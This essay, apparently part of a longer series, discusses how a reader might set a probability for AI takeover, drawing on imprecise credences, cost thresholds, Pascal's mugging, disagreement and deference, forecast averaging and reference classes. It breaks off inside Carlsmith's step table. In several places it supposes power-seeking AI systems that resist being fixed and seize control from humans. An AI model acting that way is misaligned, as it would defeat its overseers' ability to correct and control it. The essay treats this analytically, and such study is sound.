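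Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that most people will take a stated probability to mean more than a degree of belief. The probabilities they usually hear from experts, such as the chance of rain or the odds of surviving an operation, come from well-understood procedures. Suppose a financial adviser tells a client that her portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admits to guessing. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed the figure, because she thought it had been calculated.

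Valentine suggests some alternatives, but isn't very happy with any of them. A researcher can explain that there are no good models and then give a number, but people will quote the number without the explanation. Saying "a small but serious chance" is safer but less informative. Quoting the median from a survey is accurate, but hides what the researcher thinks. A researcher can also say only that the risk is far too high, but that conveys very little.

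### Standards for institutions and for individuals

Valentine's problem disappears when someone is only deciding what to believe, because that person has no audience to mislead. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) explains why a society might still want stricter standards than an individual does. Cotra, who researches AI risk and is very worried about it, had more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor's essay than most people who share her fears did.

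Courts make jurors ignore rumours about where a defendant was, even though a rumour is some evidence. Science also excludes evidence and arguments that don't meet its standards, which makes it slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the Earth, and Cotra reckons scientists took about another eighty years to reach a consensus. The standards also let people with very different starting assumptions accept what science has established. Cotra suspects that if governments felt free to act on weaker evidence, they would ban vaccines more often than they would regulate AI carefully.

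But she thinks these standards have "a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI, which is changing faster than scientists can study it. The evaluation group METR ran a randomized trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down slightly. The experiment broke down when METR turned to tools from late 2025, because programmers who didn't want to be assigned to do their normal tasks without AI dropped out or changed what they worked on. Cotra still hopes that scientists can agree on enough, soon enough, to justify serious technical standards.

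A reader can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that governments shouldn't act on probabilities of AI takeover and still need a probability for herself, if only to decide what to study or whom to vote for. Similarly, a juror can vote to acquit without changing her estimate of the defendant's guilt. The reader's probability doesn't have to be a single number, though.

### Using a range

Philosophers say that someone has an imprecise credence if a set of probabilities describes her belief better than any single probability does. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*. The encyclopedia's main article, *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), compares the set to a committee. Each member assigns a precise probability to every claim, and the members' opinions together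 represent one person's beliefs.

In a famous example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If they choose the bet they think more likely to win, their first choice requires r > b, where r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours. Their second requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. No single set of probabilities allows both. With an imprecise credence, a person can put red at exactly one third and blue anywhere from 0 to two thirds, and then prefer the bets whose odds she knows. Some economists have a simpler explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet has fixed the odds.

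A range also allows someone to be undecided. Someone who gives takeover a probability of exactly 5% must consider it more likely than drawing the one red ball from a bag of 21 and less likely than drawing it from a bag of 19. Many people would have no opinion on either comparison. Defenders of imprecise credence disagree about whether being undecided is merely allowed or whether thin evidence sometimes requires it.

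She updates a range by applying Bayes' rule to every probability in it. Suppose she thinks the probability of AI takeover is between 0.1% and 30%, then looks for a persuasive argument and finds none. In the earlier example, that result had a likelihood ratio of 4/7. Multiplying by 4/7 takes the odds at the bottom of her range from 1/999 to 4/6,993, a probability of about 0.06%, and the odds at the top from 3/7 to 12/49, a probability of about 20%.

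She has learned something, but the odds at the top of her range are still 428 times the odds at the bottom. She may also be unsure how surprising it was to find no good argument. If the likelihood ratio could be anything from 1/14 (the value for the reader who strongly expected to find one) to 1, her new range runs from 0.007% to 30%, which is wider than the range she had before her search.

### Ranges that never move

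Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem belief inertia. On one popular view, which Vallinder discusses in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, a person's set should include every probability function compatible with her evidence. If she knows almost nothing about AI takeover, the set could cover every probability between 0 and 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would then raise a probability of 1% to about 9%, but it would also raise one of about 0.1% to 1%. Each probability that moves is replaced by another in this way, so the range stays the same however strong the evidence is.

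A range of 0.1% to 30% doesn't have this problem. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would move it to between 50% and 99.8%. But she needs a reason for leaving out 0.01%. If her evidence doesn't exclude that figure, she has excluded it by judgement, which she was trying to avoid by using a range. The introduction to *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this as a dilemma for people who think beliefs should reflect only evidence, because either new evidence leaves their ranges unchanged or they prevent this in a way that seems to bring in something other than evidence.

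The philosopher Seamus Bradley considers the objection and still argues that some kinds of imprecise probability let people learn better than precise ones do. The dilemma takes away the main advantage of ranges over a single number, though it doesn't make them useless. Choosing each end of a range takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a starting probability, so someone who picks 0.1% and 30% has to make that judgement twice.

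### Acting without a single figure

People often have to act before they know the odds. Bradley mentions in his thesis that engineers must design flood defences before anyone knows how often floods will come. They can start by asking how likely a flood would have to be for the defences to be worth building, and only then ask how likely a flood is.

Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss if the disaster happens, and f the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. If p is the probability of disaster without it, the precaution is worth its cost when

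p × f × L > C, or p > C / (f × L).

A town could build a wall for £2 million that would halve the chance of a flood costing £100 million. The wall is worth building if the chance of a flood without it is above 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. Engineers who can't agree whether that chance is 10% or 60% should still agree to build the wall.

A reader whose range for AI takeover is 0.06% to 20% can sort precautions in the same way.

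| Probability at which the precaution becomes worthwhile | At 0.06% | At 20% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile | Take it |
| 2% | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile | The range doesn't settle it |
| 40% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile | Don't take it |

The policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour belong in the top row or above it, since they would be useful even if there were no risk. Most of the political argument is about precautions in the middle row. One cautious rule is to judge each option by the view of the committee member who thinks worst of it. If the precaution costs the same whatever the risk is, this means following the member who says 20%, and the rest of the range doesn't affect the decision. If she doesn't use this rule, she has to narrow the range or find a cheaper precaution.

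Some disputes that seem to be about p are about f. If restrictions on AI development would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, then f is negative, and a higher probability of disaster makes the restrictions look worse.

It also matters that p is the probability without the precaution. Another reader of their essay pointed out that this is easy to define for asteroids, which approach whether or not anyone prepares, but much harder for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them. If someone's p(doom) is only 1% because she expects governments to step in, she can't use that figure to argue that governments don't need to act.

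The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety without settling on a figure. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, which is 0.1% of the world's population.

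That calculation depends on p, the risk of extinction, more than it appears to. If p is 0.06%, nobody can reduce it by 0.1 percentage points. It is safer to assume that the work removes some fraction f of the risk. If f is 1%, the work saves about 48,000 lives in expectation when p is 0.06%, and about 16 million when p is 20%. Either would justify the cost of an institute, so Gowers can leave p open as long as 1% is a reasonable guess for f.

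### Pascal's mugging

If L is large enough, the threshold C / (f × L) falls almost to zero, and any precaution seems worthwhile. Blaise Pascal argued similarly that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. In a modern version called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands someone's wallet and promises an enormous benefit in return. However unlikely the promise is to be true, the stranger can make it large enough that paying seems worthwhile in expectation, yet almost everyone thinks paying would be foolish. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar reasoning in people who count extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent every future life.

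The usual reply, summarized in Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety*, is that Pascal's mugging involves astronomically small probabilities, whereas the chance of reducing AI risk is more like 1%, which is large enough for ordinary expected-value reasoning to work well.

Thornley (2026) points out in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that a high probability of disaster isn't enough to support that reply. He imagines a mugger who offers to save everyone from hell and adds that there is a 50% chance that everyone is going there. This is no reason to hand over the wallet, because doing so almost certainly won't make any difference. The relevant probability is the probability that paying averts the disaster, which is p × f in the formula. Thornley thinks this probability is high enough for people who work on AI safety, since the outcome is still open and few of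 them are far removed from the people who will decide it.

Suppose a treaty would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If the risk is 20%, the treaty has a 2% chance of preventing extinction. If the risk is 0.06%, the chance is 6 in 100,000. *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million dangers, which are much less likely than that. So the mugging objection fails against the treaty throughout this reader's range.

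The objection has more force against one person's contribution. If 100,000 people share equally in bringing about the treaty, each has on average a 2 in 10 million chance of making the difference when the risk is 20%, and a 6 in 10 billion chance when it is 0.06%, both below one in a million. But the same post warns against dividing up a worthwhile effort until each part looks negligible. By its rough estimate, crossing a road once without looking carries a risk of about eight in a million, and if everyone stopped looking, cars would kill many more pedestrians.

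One way to tell whether a case for action is a mugging is to count only the people now alive. Even at a probability of 6 in 10 billion, each person's share of the treaty is worth about five lives in expectation, so the case doesn't depend on imagining trillions of future people. At a probability of 10⁻²⁰, it would be worth less than a billionth of a life, and would seem worthwhile only if we also counted a vast number of imagined future people.

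## Whether to trust one's own verdict or other people's

The estimates so far depend partly on the reader's own verdict that the basic case is weak. Other people have studied the same arguments for longer and ended up worried, including some who build the AI systems in question. If they are as able as she is, her failure to be persuaded may reflect how she judges arguments more than it reflects the actual risk from AI.

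Philosophers call information like this higher-order evidence, because it is evidence about how well someone has reasoned. For example, a doctor calculates a drug dose and then remembers that she has been awake for thirty hours. She should be less sure of her answer and ask a colleague to check it, even though her tiredness doesn't affect how the drug works.

### Splitting the difference

In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly. One does the sum in her head and gets $43 each, while another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Until somebody checks, the first friend should think the two answers about equally likely.

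Conciliation means moving one's credence towards that of people who are about as likely to be right. Adam Elga defends a strong form of it, the equal weight view, on which a person gives their conclusions as much weight as her own. Christensen adds that she must judge how reliable they are without relying on her own reasoning about the disputed question. Otherwise the first friend could argue that the answer is $43, so anyone who got $45 must be bad at sums. Similarly, a reader can't conclude that Hubinger is a poor judge of AI risk just because he accepts an argument she rejects.

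Disagreements about AI takeover are messier than disagreements about a restaurant bill. Elga himself says that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither side has much reason to think the other equally likely to be right. A reader who disagrees with Hubinger about takeover may also disagree with him about what intelligence is and how training shapes a system's goals. Those further disagreements give her an excuse to keep her view, but he could use the same excuse to dismiss it.

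Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores the evidence people are disagreeing about. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 30% in some claim, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. On the equal weight view, they should both move to 80%, even though the evidence supports only 30%. Kelly at first defended a steadfast view, on which someone who has weighed the evidence correctly may keep her conclusion when an equally able person gets it wrong. On his later total evidence view, she should consider both the original evidence and the disagreement.

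The reader doesn't know whether she or her opponents weighed the evidence correctly, but she doesn't have to prove to them that she did. As *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* points out, nobody can force a radical sceptic to admit that the past existed, so a person who gave up every belief she couldn't prove to an opponent's satisfaction would have almost none left. Hubinger's disagreement should worry her more, because he is not a radical sceptic.

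### Lewis and Yudkowsky on modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) favours deference about as strongly as anyone does. Lewis thinks people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally reliable person. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, an equally good judge of trees, is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too. Adam's reasons are already included in his 80%, so moving to 60% doesn't discard them, though he may feel that it does. If he used them again to favour his own side, he would be counting them twice.

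Lewis also appeals to the accuracy of crowds. If people's errors are independent and don't lean in one direction, the average of ten guesses typically has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth.

Lewis points out that experts may already know the objection an unpersuaded reader finds convincing. After one economics class, a student may think she has a decisive argument against the minimum wage. Yet 38 economists, who all know what the first class teaches, were fairly evenly divided when polled on whether it would harm low-skilled workers' employment. Grace's list of gaps in the basic case has been public since 2022, so people who fear takeover have had time to read it. They may have answers, or other reasons for worrying. If the reader thinks her objection is new, Lewis would have her publish it and see whether the experts change their minds.

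She still has to decide who the experts are, which Lewis admits can be hard. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that nobody could make a bomb vastly more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. For AI takeover, she might consult engineers, forecasters or people who study the risk full-time. Gold points out that no established field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI. Even if she wants to defer, she will need some of her own judgement to choose whom to defer to.

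Yudkowsky attacked modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. *Book review* (2017) describes modesty as, roughly, a reluctance to believe that one knows better than the average person. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who gave all opinions equal weight would have to believe in God, since most people do. Someone who sets that majority aside is already using their own judgement about when to defer. Lewis does this, giving more weight to well-informed people who reached their views independently, and arrives at a credence of about 10% that God exists.

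Yudkowsky also imagines a superintelligent machine that judges itself only by the record of others who have believed themselves superintelligent. Since those others were patients in psychiatric hospitals, the machine would conclude that it was a patient too. He thinks the machine should use everything it knows about itself, and that people should do the same. He does defer to particular people when he has reason to. He once spent two months writing a lesson that his colleague Anna Salamon had advised against, and it failed badly. After that he became slower to disagree with her.

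This doesn't let people dismiss experts whenever they like. In *Living in an inadequate world*, Yudkowsky warns that a careless thinker will always find a reason to think a profession is broken, and will end up deciding that physicists know nothing about the Higgs boson. But if his view is right, a reader may reject Yudkowsky's own case for AI doom even though many able people accept it, provided she has good reason to trust her judgement on the subject.

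### Gowers and the layers of argument

The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined a safety institute's advisory panel without knowing how worried to be. In October 2026 he wrote that he had been unpersuaded and had always worried more about climate change than about AI. He knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought about AI much less than they had.

Part of him didn't want to think about it. He wondered how he could look his small grandson in the face if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to prevent it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian.

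Gowers describes debates like this one as having layers. The first layer is the arguments people think of as soon as they consider the question, the second is the usual replies, and the third is the replies to those. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat a first-layer argument that was answered long ago. But he admits that until recently his own arguments against the risk of extinction from AI were mostly first-layer ones. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released, and he suspects this was because he had little to offer beyond such arguments. His main argument was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone.

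In *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, a blogger who had stopped expecting doom answers critics. One critic says it doesn't matter whether a system really has goals, as long as it acts as if it does. The blogger answers that training by reward produces superhuman players of games like Go, where it is clear who has won, but that almost nothing in real life is so clear. The blogger does concede that an AI system could do a great deal of useful thinking before it had to test its ideas in the physical world. The blogger had also talked to other sceptics about this, and didn't find their arguments reassuring.

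A reader who knows only the opening arguments should give little weight to finding them unconvincing, because she would probably feel the same whether or not there were good replies to her objections. If she has studied the replies and still disagrees, her verdict deserves more weight.

Gowers responded to the disagreement by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He finished it within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. He hopes to persuade others to take the problem seriously, but says he is "far too uncertain" to argue for a particular position. He didn't adopt the figures of the people who had made him look again, and his reasons for looking again didn't require him to.

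### Arguments one cannot refute

Reading more rebuttals doesn't always bring a person closer to the truth. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who each had a convincing theory of what lay behind the story of Noah's Flood. The theories contradicted one another, so he concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history and should believe the archaeology professors.

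Alexander calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness and thinks it is often wise. If false arguments convince him as easily as true ones, finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, so he should keep his starting probability. A reader who can't find the mistake in the basic case may still be right not to act on it.

By the same reasoning, if she can't tell which arguments are good in this field, she can't trust her judgment that the basic case is bad. She also has no expert consensus to defer to, as Alexander does with archaeologists, because the people who study AI disagree so widely. Alexander himself doesn't apply the rule to AI. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and his estimates of the probability of extinction from AI have been 20% or higher.

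He also sees a drawback to the attitude. People who never acquire it are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, he writes, but only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

### Who becomes convinced

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere gives reasons to discount agreement among people who work on AI risk. He puts the chance of doom at around 10% and objects to figures like 80%. He thinks a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments for worrying, and that no community has put as much effort into arguments against it.

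A member of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, explains how this happens. Someone who hears about AI takeover and thinks the chance is at most one in a million will go and do something else rather than spend years arguing against it. The people who stay are mostly those who found the idea plausible, and they develop good answers to the objections of people who left.

Suppose 1,000 able people consider the question and only 50 are convinced. If 40 of those 50 go to work on AI risk, along with 10 of the other 950, then 80% of the people in the field are convinced, compared with 5% of everyone who considered the question. A large majority of a field can therefore believe something that most able people who considered it doubted.

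The Samotsvety forecaster adds that this doesn't make the convinced people wrong. Defenders of evolution also had ready answers to creationists. And the 950 may have thought about the question for only ten minutes each, so their doubts may be weak evidence.

Sempere has also heard worried people say that every newcomer rejects the case for a different reason, and that they can persuade each one individually. An advocate with twenty prepared answers can out-argue twenty people who each know one objection, even if the twenty objections together would outweigh the case. He also noticed that people often become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area. He thinks taking people out of their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to unusual ideas, whether or not they are true.

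Other pressures discourage people from taking the risk seriously. AI takeover sounds like science fiction, so someone who worries about it may expect colleagues to laugh. Others, like Gowers, have avoided the subject because they were afraid of what they would conclude.

### Shared sources and filtered evidence

A group's agreement is also stronger evidence if its members reached their views separately. Suppose three people each start with a 1% probability of takeover, and each finds evidence that raises it to 10%, which is a likelihood ratio of 11. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, both when takeover is coming and when it isn't, someone who learns of all three should multiply the ratios. Odds of 1 to 99 become 1,331 to 99, a probability of about 93%. If all three people got the same evidence from the same book, the probability should still be 10%.

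The worried people fall between these cases. Many have read Yudkowsky and Bostrom and talked to one another, but some have also watched AI systems at work. Sempere would like to know what people who work with the most advanced models would conclude from that experience alone. This is hard to find out because many of them may already have absorbed the safety community's concerns.

Evidence can mislead even when every item is true. Suppose someone tosses a coin twenty times and reports eight of the tosses, all of them heads. If she chose the eight at random, they are strong evidence that the coin is biased, since with a fair coin all eight would be heads only once in 256 tries. If she chose them because they were heads, they are almost no evidence of bias, since a fair coin gives at least eight heads in twenty tosses about 87% of the time.

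Sempere suspects that people on each side of the AI debate hear evidence selected in this way. A reader who knows how the selection works can correct for it by asking how many alarming examples she would expect to hear about if AI systems were safe, and how many reassuring ones if they were dangerous.

### Interests in alarm and in reassurance

Many critics think the selection is deliberate. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, repeats the charge that companies spread alarm to get regulation that keeps out new competitors.

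Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, citing a survey of mostly academic AI researchers. He also lists people who gave up or risked money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

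Alexander also points out that AI company leaders were worried about the risk before they had companies. Dario Amodei debated it with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. That makes it hard to believe that he invented the fear to sell a product. But because he was already discussing these arguments with Yudkowsky then, a reader shouldn't treat the two men's views as entirely independent.

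Mathematicians have tried to answer the charge too. Ben Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced that 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society had written to its president about the speed of AI development. They state in the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao, who published Green's announcement on his blog, supported the letter but couldn't sign it because he had worked with the industry. Green says mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing. He is probably right, but mathematical skill gives them no special knowledge of whether AI systems would try to take over.

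Companies and their staff also have reasons to be reassuring. Customers don't want a dangerous product, governments may forbid one, and an employee who owns shares would like to believe that her work is harmless. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Having an interest in the answer doesn't make either LeCun or Amodei wrong.

A conflict of interest weakens someone's testimony, but it isn't evidence for the opposite conclusion. Lewis also asks why anyone who dismisses experts as biased would be less biased herself. An unpersuaded reader has no shares to protect, but she may want to avoid worrying about an AI takeover.

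### Averaging probabilities

Suppose the reader takes other people's figures seriously. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Imagine that two equally well-informed people say 5% and 0.1%, and that all three mean the same event over the same period.

The arithmetic mean, which is the three probabilities added together and divided by three, is about 18%. She could instead turn the probabilities into odds, multiply the odds together and take the cube root:

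(1/999 × 1/19 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0375, a probability of about 3.6%.

This is the geometric mean of the odds. The two rules produce answers that differ by a factor of five from the same three estimates. The table shows what happens when one of the three people gives a more extreme figure.

| The three probabilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 50% | 18% | 3.6% |
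| One in ten million, 5%, 50% | 18% | 0.17% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 99.99% | 35% | 45% |

Some people do give such extreme figures. A reader commenting on *AI might kill everyone* guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is about one in ten million, and Roman Yampolskiy's p(doom) is 99.99%.

People defend the arithmetic mean for cases where one adviser understands the situation but nobody knows which one. If each of three advisers is equally likely to be that person, the law of total probability gives the arithmetic mean of their estimates. The mean also prevents one confident sceptic from pulling the combined probability close to zero. If one of three people says 50%, the mean can't fall below about 17%.

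The geometric mean suits cases where everyone is making a rough estimate of the same thing and errors tend to multiply the odds. It treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as one from 5% to 34%, since each multiplies the odds by about ten. Its defenders also like that it gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after combining their figures. If all three people learn something with a likelihood ratio of 10, the geometric mean comes to 27% either way, while the arithmetic mean comes to 42% if they update first and 69% if they combine first.

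Defenders of the arithmetic mean reply that the evidence was less surprising to the person who said 50% than to the person who said 0.1%, so the reader should now trust the first more and the second less. If she updates their weights by Bayes' rule, she gets 69% in either order.

The geometric mean has a worse problem with very small numbers. If one adviser says 0%, the result is 0%, whatever the others say. Whether an adviser says 0.1% or one in ten million also changes the result a lot, and hardly anyone can judge such small probabilities well. The arithmetic mean looks more suitable for AI takeover, because the advisers seem to hold different theories and not just to read the same evidence differently. But a reader who uses it has to believe that each adviser has a real chance of being right, though she can give less weight to those she trusts less.

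Neither rule can produce the 93% in the earlier example, because a mean can't be higher than the highest figure or lower than the lowest. Both rules therefore give estimates that are too cautious when people have separate evidence that supports the same conclusion.

### Deferring at a discount

Many people move only part of the way towards the worried experts' estimates, because of doubts like Sempere's. Suppose a reader's own estimate is 0.5% and the experts' is 20%. Her revised estimate depends on how much weight she gives the experts and how she averages the two numbers.

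| Weight on the experts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 10.3% | 3.4% |
| 75% | 15.1% | 8.6% |

To choose the weight, she could ask how likely the experts would be to worry if there were no danger. Suppose she thinks they would have a 90% chance of being worried if takeover were coming, and a 60% chance of being just as worried if it weren't, because of selection and shared reading. Their worry then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises her probability of takeover from 0.5% to 0.75%. If she replaces the 60% with 10%, the ratio is 9 and her probability rises to 4.3%. Her initial 0.5% mustn't already include the experts' opinions, or she will count them twice.

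The experts' figures may also reflect deference to others. In Lewis's example, Adam privately believes 80%, while Beatrice and Charlie each privately believe 40%. Beatrice moves to 60% after talking to Adam. Charlie then averages Adam's 80%, Beatrice's 60% and his own 40%, and gets 60%, although the three private opinions average about 53%. Lewis suggests that people keep two figures, the one their own reasoning supports and the one they believe after listening to others, and that they usually announce the first.

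This matters most when nearly everyone defers. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated people guessing a cow's weight one after another, each averaging what they saw with the crowd's guesses so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer, because early guesses kept more influence. If everyone after the first person gives the crowd 90% of the weight, the first person's guess still makes up about 52% of the average after 1,000 guesses, compared with 0.1% if nobody defers.

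Marc-Kevin Daoust argues in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* that people of limited ability who work together, as jurors do, may reasonably doubt that their own standards are among the best available. If each of eleven jurors independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time, so a juror does better to trust the majority than her own judgment. But if ten of them copy the first, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Because the majority is more reliable when people judge independently, it is useful that people who heard Grace's talk *Will AI end everything?* most often told her it had helped them feel able to think about the question for themselves.

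A standard discount also encourages people to exaggerate. If listeners always halve the figures they hear, a worried expert who wants them to believe 10% has a reason to say 20%, and listeners who suspect this will discount her further.

The reader can defer to other people more on some parts of the question than on others. AI engineers probably know more than she does about how soon superhuman AI might arrive, but they have less of an advantage in judging whether governments and companies could keep control of it. Suppose she thinks superhuman AI has a 20% chance of arriving within twenty years and, if it does, a 2% chance of taking over in that time, while the engineers say 80% and 25%. Multiplying gives a takeover probability of 0.4% for her and 20% for them. If she takes a weighted arithmetic mean, giving the engineers three quarters of the weight on the first question and one quarter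 on the second, she gets 65% and 7.75%, which multiply to about 5%. If she gave them three quarters of the weight on both questions, she would get about 12.5%.

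## How high the probability should be before the arguments are heard

Two people can find the same mistakes in the basic case and agree that it proves nothing, yet one may put the probability of AI takeover at 0.5% and the other at 20%. Neither has necessarily reasoned badly, because each has gone back to the probability they would have had without the argument.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, isn't surprised that estimates of the risk vary so much. People who are very worried sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone. That question makes sense for someone who starts near 50% and wants evidence before lowering their estimate, but Garfinkel starts low and wants evidence before raising his. He admits that it's unclear how to choose a starting probability, or even what one is, since hardly anybody thinks about AI takeover before hearing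 an argument for it. In practice, it is what a person would believe if they set the arguments aside, and people usually estimate it by looking for similar cases.

### Which past cases count

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI has a reference class, but people who want a starting probability use several. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for turning a record of past cases into a probability. If something happened in s out of n cases, the probability that it will happen in the next one is

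(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 keep a short record from implying certainty. The table applies Laplace's rule to two made-up records and to the two that Scott Alexander mentioned to Cowen, which cover about a hundred inventions and about a dozen extinct human species.

| Reference class | Cases that ended in extinction | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 0 of 100 | 1% |
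| Inventions that people feared might kill everyone | 0 of 10 (made up) | 8% |
| Predictions of the end of humanity | 0 of 500 (made up) | 0.2% |
| Human species that met a more intelligent one | 12 of 12 | 93% |

The probability in the second row is eight times as high as in the first because there have been fewer frightening inventions, not because they have done more harm. Their good record is therefore weaker evidence of safety. As with the collider, both rows also make the risk look lower than it should, because we wouldn't be here to record an invention that had killed everyone.

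It is reasonable to treat AI as one more invention in that companies design it, sell it and fix its faults. But earlier inventions probably couldn't work against the people trying to fix them, and AI might. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI system that wanted power would try to keep it.

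Using past predictions of doom as the reference class gives the lowest probability. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post that offers replies to sceptics, accepts the comparison as valid but weak, a rule of thumb for people who know nothing else about AI risk. It says they should then look at the evidence, and it names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the researchers who are worried. That is a good reply to someone who hasn't looked, but an unpersuaded reader has looked and found a bad argument, which makes AI doom seem more like the earlier predictions. The main weakness of this class is the same gap in the record, since a correct prediction of extinction would have left no one to record it.

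Smaller disasters do leave survivors who can count them. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds that disasters are about ten times rarer when only those that killed at least a tenth of the population are counted, and that the ones it lists were all epidemics, wars or famines. It argues that historical rates are useful even in a changed world because they show what is actually new. An AI takeover would need a new cause, though an AI system might use disease or war to carry it out.

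The last row of the table depends heavily on which rivals one includes. Humans have wiped out only a small share of all mammal species, so the extinction rate is much lower if the class extends beyond humanity's closest relatives. But few of the surviving species have much control over their own future, and an AI takeover would require only that humans lose such control, not that they go extinct. People often point out that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. People will also control much of how AI systems are made, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

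Human societies have met stronger rivals too. By 1914 European powers ruled all of Africa except Ethiopia and Liberia. Few of the conquered peoples died out, and most African countries were independent again by the 1970s. The record is terrible if any loss of control counts but much better if only lasting loss does, although the indigenous peoples of Australia and North America never got their countries back.

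Some people think AI takeover should be compared with other dangers that nobody yet understands. Garfinkel thinks a probability of around 10% is reasonable when a person first hears of one that might threaten human survival. He also thinks that if she could then study the danger properly, she would have about a 90% chance of becoming less worried. By conservation of expected evidence, if she would fall from 10% to 1% nine times out of ten, she must expect to rise to 91% the other time, since 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%.

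Climate scientists can test their models against past changes in temperature, so their estimates can move a long way from where they began. People studying AI takeover have only loose analogies and present-day systems that may differ greatly from future ones. Garfinkel therefore suspects that the danger looks large partly because it is hard to analyse, though he doesn't think it irrational to worry more for that reason. If he is right, the reader shouldn't go from 10% to 1% when she discovers that the basic case is flawed, because she still doesn't understand the danger.

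### Six steps to catastrophe

Another way to get a figure is to divide takeover into parts and estimate each one. A risk is conjunctive if it requires several things to all happen, and disjunctive if any one of several things is enough. Stealing a painting is conjunctive if the thief has to get past the gate, the guard and the alarm. The sinking of a boat with ten weak planks is disjunctive, because the failure of any one plank can sink it.

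Carlsmith's report is the best-known conjunctive estimate. He gives a probability for existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that make plans, understand what power would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. His probability for each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
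|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
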